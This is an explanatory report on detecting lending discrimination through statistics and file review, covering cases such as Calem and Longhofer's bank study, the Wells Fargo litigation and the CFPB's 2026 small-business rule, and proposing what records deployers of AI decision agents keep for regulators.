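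The bank in Calem and Longhofer's case was large and lent in several markets. Examiners chose its ordinary home-purchase loans in one metropolitan area, where the screen showed that it had denied 17.3 percent of matched minority applications and 8.4 percent of their White matches. They selected 420 files, matching each minority applicant with up to three similar White applicants. They dropped 10 files that the bank had miscoded or could not find. They analysed another 70, from a special loan programme, separately and found no evidence of discrimination in them. In the remaining 340 files, the bank had denied 30 of 154 minority applicants (19 percent) and 13 of 186 White applicants (7 percent).

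Examiners collected 72 items of data on each application. The bank said it gave little weight to minor late payments, and the data supported this. The best predictor from applicants' credit histories was a single yes-or-no variable that recorded whether the applicant had any bankruptcy, foreclosure, court judgment or debt sent to a collection agency. The final model also included the applicant's debts, income, savings and job stability, the loan-to-value ratio, the season, and whether a broker had submitted the application.

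The economists used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of approval. Being a minority applicant multiplied them by 0.34. The effect on the chance of denial depends on the rest of the application:

| | White: odds of approval | White: chance of denial | Minority: odds of approval | Minority: chance of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, no recorded flaws | 37 to 1 | 2.6% | 12.6 to 1 | 7.3% |
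| Same, but borrowing over 80% of the property's value | 12.9 to 1 | 7.2% | 4.4 to 1 | 18.5% |

For the applicant in the first row, minority status lowered the chance of approval by 4.7 percentage points and made denial 2.8 times as likely. (The paper's text gives 4.56 points, but its regression results give 4.72, and only the second figure matches the ratio.) For the applicant in the second row, the same multiplier lowered the chance of approval by 11.4 points. Anyone reporting a percentage-point effect from a logistic model should therefore say which applicant it describes. The result was significant at the 2 percent level, so it was unlikely to be due to chance, but a factor missing from the model could still explain it.

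### Compare denied applicants with the weakest approved ones

The Federal Reserve's software next paired each denied application with an approved one that was no stronger according to the model. Examiners read these files regardless of the regression result, because a loan officer's handwritten note can show unequal treatment that doesn't appear in an average.

The interagency procedures describe how to make a similar comparison by hand. Examiners sample denied minority applicants and approved White applicants, including any cases where the lender made an exception to its own rules. They exclude applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, since discrimination is more likely in close cases. For each remaining applicant, they record the applicant's qualifications, the reason for any denial and the help the lender gave.

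That help can change the figures being compared. In an invented case that extends an example in the procedures, a lender denied three minority applicants because of their debts and approved three White applicants with similar debts. The underwriter counted overtime pay for the first White applicant but not for the first minority applicant.

| Applicant | Decision | Debt-to-income ratio in the file | Ratio with everyone's overtime counted |
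|---|---|---|---|
| Minority 1 | Denied | 46% | 41% |
| Minority 2 | Denied | 44% | 44% |
| Minority 3 | Denied | 49% | 48% |
| White 1 | Approved | 42% | 42% |
| White 2 | Approved | 39% | 39% |
| White 3 | Approved | 45% | 45% |

Examiners start with the strongest denied applicant, called the benchmark, and look for "overlap approvals", which are approved applicants who were no better qualified. Minority 2 is the benchmark under the ratios recorded in the file, and White 3 is the only overlap. Minority 1 becomes the benchmark when overtime is counted for everyone, and White 1 and White 3 both overlap. An examiner who relied on the recorded ratios would have missed the applicant with the best grounds for complaint.

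If examiners find few marginal White approvals, they read more approved files. They may find more such approvals, or they may establish that the lender seldom approves marginal applicants of any race, which would make the minority denials look less suspicious.

A weakness of this method is that a merely inconsistent lender will also produce overlaps. Suppose 20 marginal applicants from each group apply, and a careless lender approves 10 from each group more or less at random. If an examiner compares each of the 10 minority denials with each of the 10 White approvals, the approved White applicant will be the weaker one in about half of the 100 pairs, even though the lender treated the groups alike. The White denials and minority approvals would show about as many overlaps in the other direction, but the standard samples leave them out. An examiner who finds overlaps should read those files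 too before inferring a pattern.

The lender must explain any apparent difference in treatment. It might show that White 3 had large savings and that it also approved minority applicants with similar debts and savings. If the explanation is not credible, the agency may find that the lender discriminated. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was prejudiced or meant to discriminate.

### What the files contained

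In Calem and Longhofer's case, examiners read the files of all 43 denied applicants. Assigning each denial to one category, based on the list of reasons in the paper, gives these totals:

| What the review found | Minority denials | White denials |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable information or an incomplete application | 14 | 6 |
| Unpaid collections, with no paperwork problem | 5 | 1 |
| Another fact missing from the model | 5 | 3 |
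| Nothing beyond the model's own factors | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 13 |

Nearly half of the denials were therefore mainly about paperwork. When the economists reran the regression without the other denials, minority applicants were still significantly more likely to be turned down. Applications from brokers accounted for this gap.

The economists also left out the paperwork denials and all the brokered applications. Among the 169 applications that remained, the minority disadvantage was still significant, though only just. The examiners explained it mainly by unpaid collections. The model included whether an applicant's debts had ever gone to a collection agency, but not whether the applicant had since paid them. The examiners found no case in which the bank had treated comparable minority and White applicants with unpaid collections differently. Other denials had unusual causes. For example,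 the bank turned down one minority and one White applicant because each wanted to buy a flat in a building with many vacancies.

The paperwork denials raised an obvious concern that the bank had helped minority applicants less than White applicants. Among the files denied for this reason, examiners found no sign that the bank had spent less time on those of minority applicants. They concluded that there was no evidence of illegal discrimination.

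### Did the review clear the bank?

Calem and Longhofer present the case as a success for file review. They are right that the regression alone could not have justified an accusation, but the review left more unexplained than its conclusion suggests.

The bank denied 9.1 percent of all minority applicants in the sample over paperwork, compared with 3.2 percent of White applicants. That difference makes up almost half of the raw gap. Comparing the effort spent on denied files cannot rule out unequal help, because help that worked would be in the approved files. Suppose 40 applicants from each group leave out proof of income. An underwriter phones the employers of 30 White and 10 minority applicants, which always solves the problem, and sends everyone else two letters, which fail 40 percent of the time:

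| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Employer phoned, then approved | 30 | 10 |
| Two letters, then approved | 6 | 18 |
| Two letters, then denied | 4 | 12 |

White applicants were three times as likely to get the phone call. An examiner who reads only the denied files will miss this difference, because every file contains the same two letters and the underwriter appears to have treated both groups equally. To detect the difference, the examiner has to find all the applications that were incomplete at some point and compare what the lender did next for each group.

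If the files record each call and letter, an analyst can count them to help judge whether a bank made equal efforts to verify information, although Calem and Longhofer consider statistics the wrong tool for this. They also suggest that brokers screen out applicants with poor credit, so the brokered applications that fail tend to fail on paperwork. This would explain why paperwork caused 12 of the 14 brokered denials, but not why 10 of those 12 applicants were from minority groups. The brokers, the bank or the applicants' own circumstances could have been responsible.

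The explanation based on unpaid collections needed a further check. A factor that appears in denied files explains a gap only if the lender also denied White applicants who had it. The paper does not report how many approved applicants had unpaid collections. About 83 of the 340 applicants had a bankruptcy, collection or similar entry on their credit reports, so examiners could have noted which of those reports showed unpaid collections and rerun the model.

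Some denials also remain puzzling. Calem and Longhofer write that only two files contained no factors beyond those in the model, but their list shows no additional factor for nine. One of the nine files belonged to a minority applicant whose chance of approval, as estimated by the model, was 97 percent. The only problem listed for that applicant is a poor credit history, which the model already included. The examiners may have seen more in the file than the list shows.

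Examiners can also be too ready to accept a lender's reasons for denial, because most denied applicants have some flaw and someone looking for a reason to deny them will usually find one. Munnell and her colleagues met this problem in Boston, where most individual denials looked defensible but the overall pattern did not. One safeguard would be to give a second examiner a mix of approved and denied files, with the decisions and any signs of race removed, and ask which applicants the lender's policy would approve. If the second examiner approves many of the denied minority applicants but few of the denied White ones, the reasons in the files do not fully explain the gap.

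### From a disparity to proof of its cause

Courts may also want to know what caused a gap. In February 2022, a Black borrower from Georgia sued Wells Fargo. Five more lawsuits followed between March and June, after Bloomberg reported that the bank had approved 47 percent of Black borrowers' refinancing applications in 2020, compared with 71 percent at other lenders. A court merged the six lawsuits into one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*. The plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of at least 119,100 minority applicants, but in August 2025 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let them proceed as a class (*Order re Class Certification*, 2025).

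The plaintiffs' expert found that a significant gap in approval rates remained after she adjusted for the main underwriting factors. The bank's expert largely accepted her calculation, but said that nobody could know why the bank had denied the applicants without reading at least a sample of their files.

The plaintiffs blamed the bank's underwriting software. To bring a disparate-impact claim, they needed evidence that this particular system had caused the gap, and the judge found they had none that applied to the whole class. One part of the software contained 14,000 rules, and human underwriters made the final decisions. The plaintiffs said the bank itself had identified three factors in its credit score that might stand in for race. The judge answered that the plaintiffs, not the bank, had to prove the cause.

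To show that the members of their proposed classes were creditworthy, the plaintiffs chose people the bank had denied even though its own score or an outside underwriting system had approved them. This created a further difficulty, because it is hard to see how a score could have caused the denial of someone it had approved.

A better test was possible in principle, because the bank described its score as simple enough to calculate by hand. An expert could recalculate the score without each suspect factor in turn, then read the files of the applicants whose scores improved. Suppose removing one factor would move 200 denied minority applicants into a better risk class, but the files show that underwriters denied 150 of them over low appraisals. The factor could then explain at most 50 of those denials. This test requires outcome data, the model and the files, and few outsiders have access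 to all three.

The ruling left the plaintiffs free to pursue their claims individually and did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. Law360's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* lists no later decision. In a separate suit, shareholders accused the bank's leaders of mismanagement through discriminatory hiring and lending. A court approved a $110 million settlement of that suit in May 2026. The settlement includes a $100 million fund for mortgage assistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026).

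Another case may give plaintiffs more access to a lender's model. Minority applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union after CNN reported racial disparities in its approval rates. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that an appeals court revived part of their class action in February 2026 by two votes to one. The court agreed that the applicants could not seek damages as a class. But it held that the trial judge had acted too early in rejecting a class seeking a court order against the lender's practices, because neither side had yet gathered evidence. The applicants say the lender keeps the variables in its underwriting algorithm secret. If the ruling stands, they may be able to demand those variables. Navy Federal Credit Union (2026) asked the Supreme Court in April for more time to file an appeal.

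The Justice Department can sue on behalf of borrowers without assembling a class. In July 2012 it sued Wells Fargo on behalf of more than 34,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers, alleging a pattern of discrimination between 2004 and 2009. A court entered a consent order that September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Wells Fargo Bank*. A consent order is a settlement with the force of a court order. The case against Townstone, which began with a redlining screen, also ended in a settlement. Such settlements can compensate borrowers sooner than a trial would, but they leave open whether the evidence would have proved discrimination in court.

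### Keep what a reviewer will need

To make a file review possible, a lender needs to keep both approved and denied files, including earlier versions of any figures that staff corrected. It should also keep dated records of each request, reminder and reply. Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Cert. Bid In Rate-Lock Extension Fee Suit* describes a case in which customers objected to fees Wells Fargo charged after closing delays. The judge refused to certify a class because only the individual files could show whether the borrower or the bank had caused each delay.

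Reasons for denial must be specific enough to check. Under the interagency procedures, examiners ask whether facts in the file support the stated reason and whether the lender gave the applicant an accurate explanation. Examiners can't do much to check a reason like "unverifiable information" unless the file also shows which item the lender could not verify and how it tried to verify it.

Finally, reviewers need comparable cases. A small lender may have too few marginal applicants in one year, so it should keep its files longer, along with the version of the policy that applied to each decision.

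Examiners in the 340-file case did not record every detail of each credit report because reading files takes a lot of time. Chernin and colleagues note that AI increasingly lets statistical analysis include some of the qualitative information in files. For example, a program could count the reminders in every application, approved or denied, while examiners check a sample of its work by hand.

Examiners can also question the loan officer when a file is unclear. If an AI agent handled the application, they could ask it why it stopped pursuing a missing document, but its answer might be a plausible reconstruction rather than the actual reason. They would need a record the system made at the time.

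## Define what an AI agent's deployer must record

Records of an agent's work are useful to a regulator only if every deployer counts the same things. HMDA has a common unit because a mortgage application is easy to count. Someone makes a formal request, one named lender answers it, and the answer is one of a short list of results. An agent's work often has no formal request or clear end.

### Decide what counts as one case

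Suppose an agent answers a person's question on Monday, looks up their account on Tuesday, and stops work on Friday because a document hasn't arrived. There has been no formal application or refusal. The same person may start three conversations about one loan, while one agent run may rank 500 job applicants for a recruiter who reads only the first 20 applications.

The CFPB faced a milder form of this problem with small-business loans. Its 2023 reporting rule required lenders to record whether each business applied in person, by phone, online or by post. The bureau dropped that field in *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), partly because many businesses deal with a lender several times through different channels, and the field captured only the moment of submission. Agents will increase the number of interactions, but their software can also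 timestamp each one automatically, which makes it practical to report the steps separately.

A workable unit for record-keeping is the case, meaning one person seeking one thing from one deployer. A case opens when the person makes contact or the agent acts on the person's information, whichever happens first. The second condition covers people who never approached the deployer, such as candidates whom a recruiting agent finds in a database and rejects. The case closes when there is a result, or when nothing has happened for a fixed period, such as 30 days. If the person returns within that period, the new conversation belongs to the old case. The deployer keeps one decision record for each case, with a list of dated events attached.

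*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a more detailed chain for auditors, called "decision–action lineage". The chain runs from the source data through the agent's inferences, recommendation, decision and action to the effect. It has minimum fields for each stage and an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. A regulator doesn't need to receive the whole chain, but a deployer that keeps one can extract the reportable events from it. The chain also records recommendations separately from decisions, which matters when an underwriter signs off on an agent's summary.

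### Report six kinds of event

| Event | When it happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The case opens | How many people had a chance of success |
| Request for further information | The agent asks for something that it does not ask of everyone | Extra demands on one group |
| Product or price offered | The agent describes an option or quotes terms, whether or not the person accepts | Steering and unequal offers |
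| Approval or refusal | The deployer grants or denies what the person wanted | Unequal decisions |
| Hand-over to a human | A member of staff takes over or reviews the case | Who gets personal help, and who decides |
| Abandonment | The case closes without a decision | People who drop out, or whom the agent drops |

The regulator can't identify an extra request without knowing what the deployer asks of everyone, so the deployer should file a list of its standard requests and report any change to it. The record of offers must include every set of terms the agent quoted, not only the one in the final decision. HMDA records show when an applicant turned down an approved loan, but not the alternative rates and terms the lender quoted, so they cannot settle the dispute about menus of rates and points.

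The definition of refusal has to include decisions that nobody announces. A recruiter who reads only 20 of 500 ranked applications has in effect refused the other 480, and a deployer that reported only rejection letters might omit all of them. For an abandoned case, the record should show who owed the next reply. Otherwise, a person who ignored two reminders would look the same as one whose uploaded document the agent never opened.

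### Count from the first contact

Whether a gap between groups appears can depend on whether the records start at first contact or at the completed application. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups contact a deployer. Its agent asks 300 people in group A and 100 in group B for extra documents, and half of those it asks give up. It then refuses 10 percent of completed applications in each group.

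| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Made contact | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received a request for extra documents | 300 | 100 |
| Gave up | 150 | 50 |
| Completed an application | 850 | 950 |
| Refused | 85 | 95 |
| Approved | 765 | 855 |

An analyst can divide these numbers in several ways:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per completed application | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals per contact | 8.5% | 9.5% |
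| Approvals per contact | 76.5% | 85.5% |

This deployer would pass the usual screen, which compares refusals per completed application. Refusals per contact would even make the agent appear to favour group A, because it can't refuse people who have already given up. Only approvals per contact show that group A did worse, by nine percentage points. The standard error of that gap is about 1.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

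The events also show that the gap arose only from how often the agent asked for documents, since half of those asked gave up in both groups and the refusal rates match. If everyone who gave up had completed an application and faced the same 10 percent refusal rate, group A would have had 135 more approvals and group B 45 more. The real loss would be smaller if most of the people who gave up would not have been approved anyway.

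None of this establishes discrimination. The deployer may ask every self-employed person for tax returns, and group A may include more self-employed people. To check, the analyst needs to know what prompted each request. The analyst can then compare how often the agent asked self-employed people in each group. If the rates match, the agent applied the rule evenly, but the deployer may still not need the rule.

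In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of disparity in real models. They wrote fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the names to suggest different races and sexes. In one version of the test, the model could request more information before deciding. In hiring, Anthropic's Haiku model did so for 16.7 percent of profiles with names suggesting a Black woman, 10 percent of those with names suggesting a White man, and 8.3 percent of those in each of three of the other groups. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the groups.

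That result is only mildly reassuring. With 60 answers per group, the standard error of a gap between 16.7 and 8.3 percent is about six points, assuming the answers are independent. The experiment could easily have missed a true doubling of the request rate, although it would probably have detected a gap as large as that between 30 and 10 percent. The models also never received the information they asked for, and no real person had to decide whether to supply it. Outcome records from deployed agents would cover far more cases and would include the people who gave up.

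The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, returned a request for more information on 42 to 50 percent of the hiring profiles, while Haiku did so on 8 to 17 percent. A deployer that switched models could therefore multiply its document requests without changing its own rules.

### The fields of a decision record

To trace a gap to its source, an analyst needs to know which system handled each case and what instructions and information it had. The table below continues the example of the invented borrower whose mortgage application a lender denied in April 2026 for "unverifiable information", now assuming that an agent handled her paperwork.

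The last column shows which fields deployers could take from ordinary software logs. It is based on the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a project that defines common formats for such logs. Its *Gen AI* lists the fields for AI systems, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* states which of them are required when software creates or calls an agent.

| Field | Invented entry | Reason to record it | In standard agent logs? |
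|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | 04417 | Connects events and later results | Partly: conversations have numbers, but a case may include several |
| Deployer | The lender | Identifies who made the decision | No |
| Agent, model and version | Agent K 3.2, with the dated version of its model | Lets analysts pool deployers and separate versions | Yes, when available |
| Instructions in force | Version 14 | The same model can act differently under new instructions | Optional |
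| Tools used | Email, income calculator, underwriting software | Shows what the agent did | Yes |
| Human involvement | Underwriter read the agent's summary but not the file | Shows whether review could have changed the result | No |
| Facts relied on | Income of $84,000 from pay stubs, without overtime | Reveals figures that the agent chose or changed | Partly: logs can hold what the agent received |
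| Stated reason | Employment not verified after one email | Gives an examiner something to check | No |
| Result | Denied on 20 April | Needed for every comparison | No |
| Later outcome | None, because there was no loan | Allows tests of whether the bar was equally high | No |
| Demographic source | Applicant's own answer | Some sources are less accurate than others | No |

Standard logs describe the software well but contain little about what happened to the person. They have no field for the applicant, the decision or a human reviewer. A deployer would have to add those from its own case-management system, matching records by case number. The agent's messages may mention a refusal, but someone would have to convert that text into a standard code.

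A deployer that automates its reporting could mistake the conventions' "finish reason" log field for the reason the lender denied the loan. The field records why the model stopped generating text, such as reaching a length limit.

The fields that logs already hold also need tighter rules. An application can request a model by a general name and receive a particular dated version. The conventions record both, and the regulator needs the dated version. The log's "provider" may be a hosting platform instead of the company that developed the model. The agent's identifier is free text, and the conventions do not supply a shared register of agents. If 40 lenders buy the same product, they may log 40 different identifiers, and analysts could not pool their records. The regulator would have to publish a common list of codes that lists each version separately.

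OpenTelemetry makes recording the instructions and messages optional and lets logging software shorten them. These conventions are also still in development, so the format may change. A reporting rule should therefore list the required fields instead of telling deployers to keep "standard logs". For instructions, the deployer can report a version number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. An examiner who later asks for the instructions can recompute the hash to check that the deployer has produced the right ones.

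The facts field should hold each important figure both as the agent first received it and as the agent used it. Otherwise the records would not show unequal treatment, such as counting overtime for only some applicants. Logs of retrieved documents and tool results show what reached the agent, but not which parts affected the decision. The agent's stated reason may not be the real one, but it is still worth recording because an examiner can compare it with the events. In this case, the events would show a single email to the employer, and an analyst could count how many attempts the agent made for every other applicant whose employer did not reply.

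When a person reviews an agent's recommendation, the deployer should record what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer followed the recommendation. A box marked "human approved" is not enough. If reviewers followed all of an agent's 2,000 recommendations after reading only its summaries, an examiner should treat the agent as the decision-maker until the deployer shows otherwise.

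### What the small-business lending rule left out

Every field has a cost, and deployers will ask a regulator to start with fewer. The CFPB recently had this argument over small-business loans. Congress ordered a collection similar to HMDA for them in 2010, in section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The bureau issued a broad rule in 2023, lenders sued, and courts paused the deadlines for some of them. On 1 May 2026 the bureau published a much narrower version:

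| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders that must report | At least 100 small-business loans a year | At least 1,000 |
| Largest business covered | $5 million in yearly revenue | $1 million |
| Denial reasons | Required | Dropped |
| Interest rates and fees | Required | Dropped |
| How the business applied, and whether through a third party | Required | Dropped |
| Result, amounts requested and approved, revenue and industry | Required | Kept |
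| Race, ethnicity and sex of owners | Required | Kept in less detail |

The CFPB argues that a long-lived data collection should start with the main lenders, products and fields. Lenders need time to learn the system, and a complicated first version could produce bad data or drive small lenders out of the market. The bureau points to HMDA, which began with few fields and gained its first pricing field more than two decades later. It estimates that the narrower rule still covers 92 to 93 percent of small-business loans from banks and credit unions, compared with 94 to 95 percent under the old one. The bureau now holds that a field must be useful enough to justify the complexity it adds. It says denial reasons add little when the lender already reports whether it denied the application, and applicants can already get those reasons from the lender.

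The national percentage does not show how many lenders would no longer have to report. Silver (2026), in *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB’s Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, reports that the number of banks and credit unions covered falls from about 1,700 to 181, and other lenders from about 610 to 31. Only a quarter of rural bank and credit union branches belong to an institution that must report, down from about two-thirds. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Comment to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), written with four civil rights and community groups, adds that coverage by value would fall to about 60 percent. It also rejects the comparison with HMDA, arguing that the mortgage data started small because the 1975 law required little, whereas Congress wrote section 1071 after decades of experience with mortgage records.

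Critics also doubt that the savings justify losing the data. The bureau estimated the ongoing cost of the 2023 rule at $8 to $34 per application, depending on the lender's volume, and Silver notes that the 2026 changes save only $1 to $8 of that. These figures exclude the one-time cost of setting up a system, but that cost is a better reason to exempt small lenders than to drop fields at large ones.

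The case against requiring denial reasons is particularly weak. The bureau acknowledges that lenders already collect and store them for notices to applicants, although in slightly different categories, which it could have adopted. In Calem and Longhofer's case, examiners could have used denial reasons to find the paperwork denials before opening a file, which they could not have done from the results alone.

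Whether to require pricing data is a harder choice. Suppose a lender approves 90 percent of applicants in two groups but charges one group 9 percent interest and the other 11 percent. The second group would pay about $1,000 more a year on a $50,000 loan, and the 2026 data would not show it. But the 2023 rule had left out credit scores, again because of complexity, so a gap in prices could have reflected a difference in risk that the data omitted. Lenders feared that outsiders would misread such gaps. The law firm Steptoe observes in *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* that removing prices and denial reasons reduces lenders' fair-lending risk. That risk could fall because lenders face fewer false accusations or because less real discrimination is discovered. A regulator should therefore choose fields in sets, so that anyone who sees a price or a refusal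 can also see the main facts that might justify it.

A regime for agents could start with a few kinds of decision, such as hiring and lending, but require the full set of fields for each. It could also require deployers to keep more than they report. For example, if deployers had to store their agents' instructions, a regulator that decided in 2030 that it needed them could also get those from earlier years. Without those records, a deployer may be unable to reconstruct what its agent was doing.

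The regulator should also design the reporting threshold differently, counting an agent's decisions across all deployers as well as at each one. If 200 employers each use the same agent to screen 300 applicants a year, it screens 60,000 applicants, yet no employer comes near a threshold of 1,000.

### Protect the people in the records

An agent's full log is much more intrusive than a HMDA record. It may contain medical letters, bank statements and whatever else a person told the agent, including people who only asked a question. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, instructions, and the information passing to and from tools may all be sensitive. Most of this material can stay with the deployer unless an examiner asks for it:

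| | Deployer keeps | Regulator receives | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and documents | Full text | Only on request | Nothing |
| Agent, model and version | Full details | Full details | Full details |
| Instructions | Full text | Version and hash | Nothing |
| Event times | Exact time | Date | Month |
| Facts relied on | Figures and evidence | Figures | Broad ranges |
| Stated reason | Text and code | Code and item concerned | Broad category |
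| Demographics | Held apart from the agent | As collected | Broad groups |

Removing names would not make the public version anonymous. Suppose a deployer's 2,000 cases in one month include the day of contact (30 possibilities), the census tract (20), an age band (6), a racial group (5) and the result (4). That makes 72,000 combinations, so most people would share theirs with nobody else, and a neighbour who knew when someone had applied might be able to look up the result. If the public version gave only the month and replaced the 20 tracts with two counties, there would be 240 combinations, averaging about eight people each. The publisher would still have to merge or remove the rare ones. Researchers could no longer study individual neighbourhoods, but they could compare the same agent at different deployers.

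The CFPB has put off this decision for small-business loans. It plans to collect a full year of data, analyse the risk of identifying applicants, and then propose which fields to change or withhold. This order is sensible because the risk depends on how rare the combinations of values in the data are. Waiting also delays outside scrutiny, and Silver expects no public data before 2030. An agency could publish summary tables in the meantime, as the bureau suggested in 2023.

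Section 1071 also requires a "firewall" that keeps applicants' demographic answers from the employees who decide on their loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* explains that lenders can make an exception if they tell the applicant and a firewall is not feasible, for example because the same person has to collect the answers and decide on the loan. An agent should rarely need that exception, because the deployer can store the answers in a database that the agent has no permission to open. The log of the agent's tools would show any attempt to open it. The agent could still infer race from a name or a letter.

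Deployers also need a date for deleting old material. Keeping every conversation indefinitely would expose people to leaks, but deleting unfinished conversations after a few days would destroy the evidence about people who gave up. Deployers should keep the full text at least until the regulator has screened that year's records and had time to request files, and longer if they are under investigation.

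### Set the timetable, checks and cost

If deployers file yearly, as lenders do under HMDA, they may replace an agent more than once before regulators see the records. Quarterly reports from large deployers would shorten the delay, but each would cover fewer decisions. Lender C's six-point gap, for example, had a z-score of 2.9 on a year's applications but would have only 1.4 on a quarter of them, too low to be significant. Analysts should receive the data quarterly but combine quarters in which the agent and its instructions stayed the same, because an average across versions can hide a fault in one of them. Deployers can report later outcomes, such as missed payments or whether a new employee stayed, in a yearly update under the same case number.

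The most important check is whether any cases are missing. Suppose the deployer in the first-contact example has software that deletes unfinished conversations. The deployer would honestly report 850 contacts from group A and 950 from group B, with 90 percent approved in each, and the nine-point gap would disappear, even if every remaining record were correct. To catch the error, the regulator should compare the number of reported cases with a count from another source, such as the website's record of conversations opened. Here, the website would have recorded 2,000 conversations, but the deployer would have reported only 1,800.

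Before accepting a file, software can check that every case has a first contact and an ending, that no decision comes before the facts it relied on, and that every refusal has a reason. Examiners can then compare a random sample of records with the full logs. Greenberg Traurig notes that under the small-business rule, the CFPB will not penalise lenders' good-faith mistakes for a year, and after that lenders can rely on set error tolerances. A similar grace period would suit deployers, but a tolerance for total errors would not be enough, so regulators should check error rates separately for each group. The deleted conversations are only 10 percent of all cases, but they are 15 percent of group A's and 5 percent of group B's, and that difference creates the false result.

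Counting from first contact also produces far more records than counting applications. Suppose an agent handles a million enquiries a year, of which 50,000 become applications. At $8 each, the low end of the CFPB's estimate for small-business loans, full records for all enquiries would cost $8 million. If the deployer kept full records only for the 50,000 applications and a random sample of 20,000 other enquiries, the cost would fall to $560,000. An analyst would count each sampled enquiry 47.5 times to represent the 950,000 that did not become applications. The regulator should choose the sample, for example by announcing after each quarter ends which final digits of the case number to include. The deployer would have to keep logs of every enquiry until then, so sampling would reduce the cost of preparing records more than the cost of storing them.

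Automatic logging should bring the cost per record below $8, since the software already has data on which model and tools it used. The expensive fields will probably be those missing from the logs, such as a verified reason for refusal, the later outcome and the person's demographic group. Demographic group is especially hard to obtain for someone who asks an agent one question and leaves.

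## Establish who was affected when demographic data are missing

An analyst cannot compare two groups without knowing who belongs to each. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but most other US lenders are not allowed to. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that credit card and car loan companies have to show that they do not discriminate by race without asking applicants what race they are.

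### Four ways to learn a person's group

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | The questions on a mortgage application | People decline to answer, or staff don't ask |
| Have staff observe | A loan officer records race from appearance or surname | Staff guess wrong, and they never see online applicants |
| Link to official data | Match applicants to voter files that record race | Only some states record it, and only for registered voters |
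| Infer | Estimate race from surname and address | The result is a probability, not a fact |

Asking people is the best of these methods when they answer. Under the HMDA rules, lenders fall back on observation when someone applies in person and declines to answer. An agent that dealt with people by video could do the same, but it would then be judging the race of someone whose case it was handling.

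Asking people for demographic information can fail, as it has in mortgage lending. The share of mortgage records without this information has risen since 2019, according to the CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024). Some of these applicants chose not to answer, but lenders never asked others. In November 2023 the CFPB fined Bank of America $12 million after finding that, between 2016 and late 2020, hundreds of its loan officers had not asked for the information and had falsely recorded that applicants declined to give it. Over one three-month period, loan officers reported that every applicant had declined, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America Over Mortgage Lending Data Submissions*. The bank had warning of the problem from a 2013 internal audit that found a non-response rate of 13 percent, according to NAFCU's *CFPB Orders Bank of America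 to Pay $12 million*. The CFPB's order required the bank to record and audit phone applications, and the CFPB ended it in June 2025 after the bank had met its terms.

An average non-response rate of 13 percent can hide a few loan officers who never ask, so a regulator should calculate the rate for each officer. Even if 30 percent of all applicants declined to answer, the chance that ten in a row would decline is about six in a million. The equivalent check for agents is to compare non-response rates between versions, since an update could drop the question without anyone noticing.

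Missing answers distort a comparison most when they are related to the decision. Lender C in the screening example denied 72 of 400 minority applicants (18 percent) and 12 percent of White applicants. Suppose race is missing for 30 of the denied minority applicants and 40 of the approved ones, but for no White applicants. The recorded minority denial rate is then 42 of 330, or 12.7 percent, and the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.7. The denial rate among applicants of unknown race is 43 percent, which is a warning sign, so an analyst should always report results for them as a separate group.

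### Infer race from a surname and an address

The usual method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common names. It then uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to take account of where the applicant lives:

Probability of a group = (group's share of the surname × share of the group's members who live in the area) / (the same product added up over all groups)

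Suppose an applicant has a surname that is 60 percent White and 35 percent Black, and lives in a census tract that is home to one in every 100,000 White Americans and six in every 100,000 Black Americans:

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Group's members living in the tract, per 100,000 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Product | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
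| Probability (product divided by 2.80) | 21% | 75% | 4% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant is probably White, with a 35 percent chance of being Black. Adding the address raises that chance to 75 percent.

Multiplying the two figures is correct only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The census puts people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese descent in one Asian category, but an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern United States. The census figures also describe residents, who may differ from loan applicants.

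The CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants who had reported their race and found it more accurate than surname or address alone (*Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*, 2014). Many of the lenders, vendors and former regulators whom Black and colleagues interviewed called it the industry standard. They credited this to the CFPB's paper, which gave companies a free, public method they could all agree on.

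### Why good guesses can still give the wrong gap

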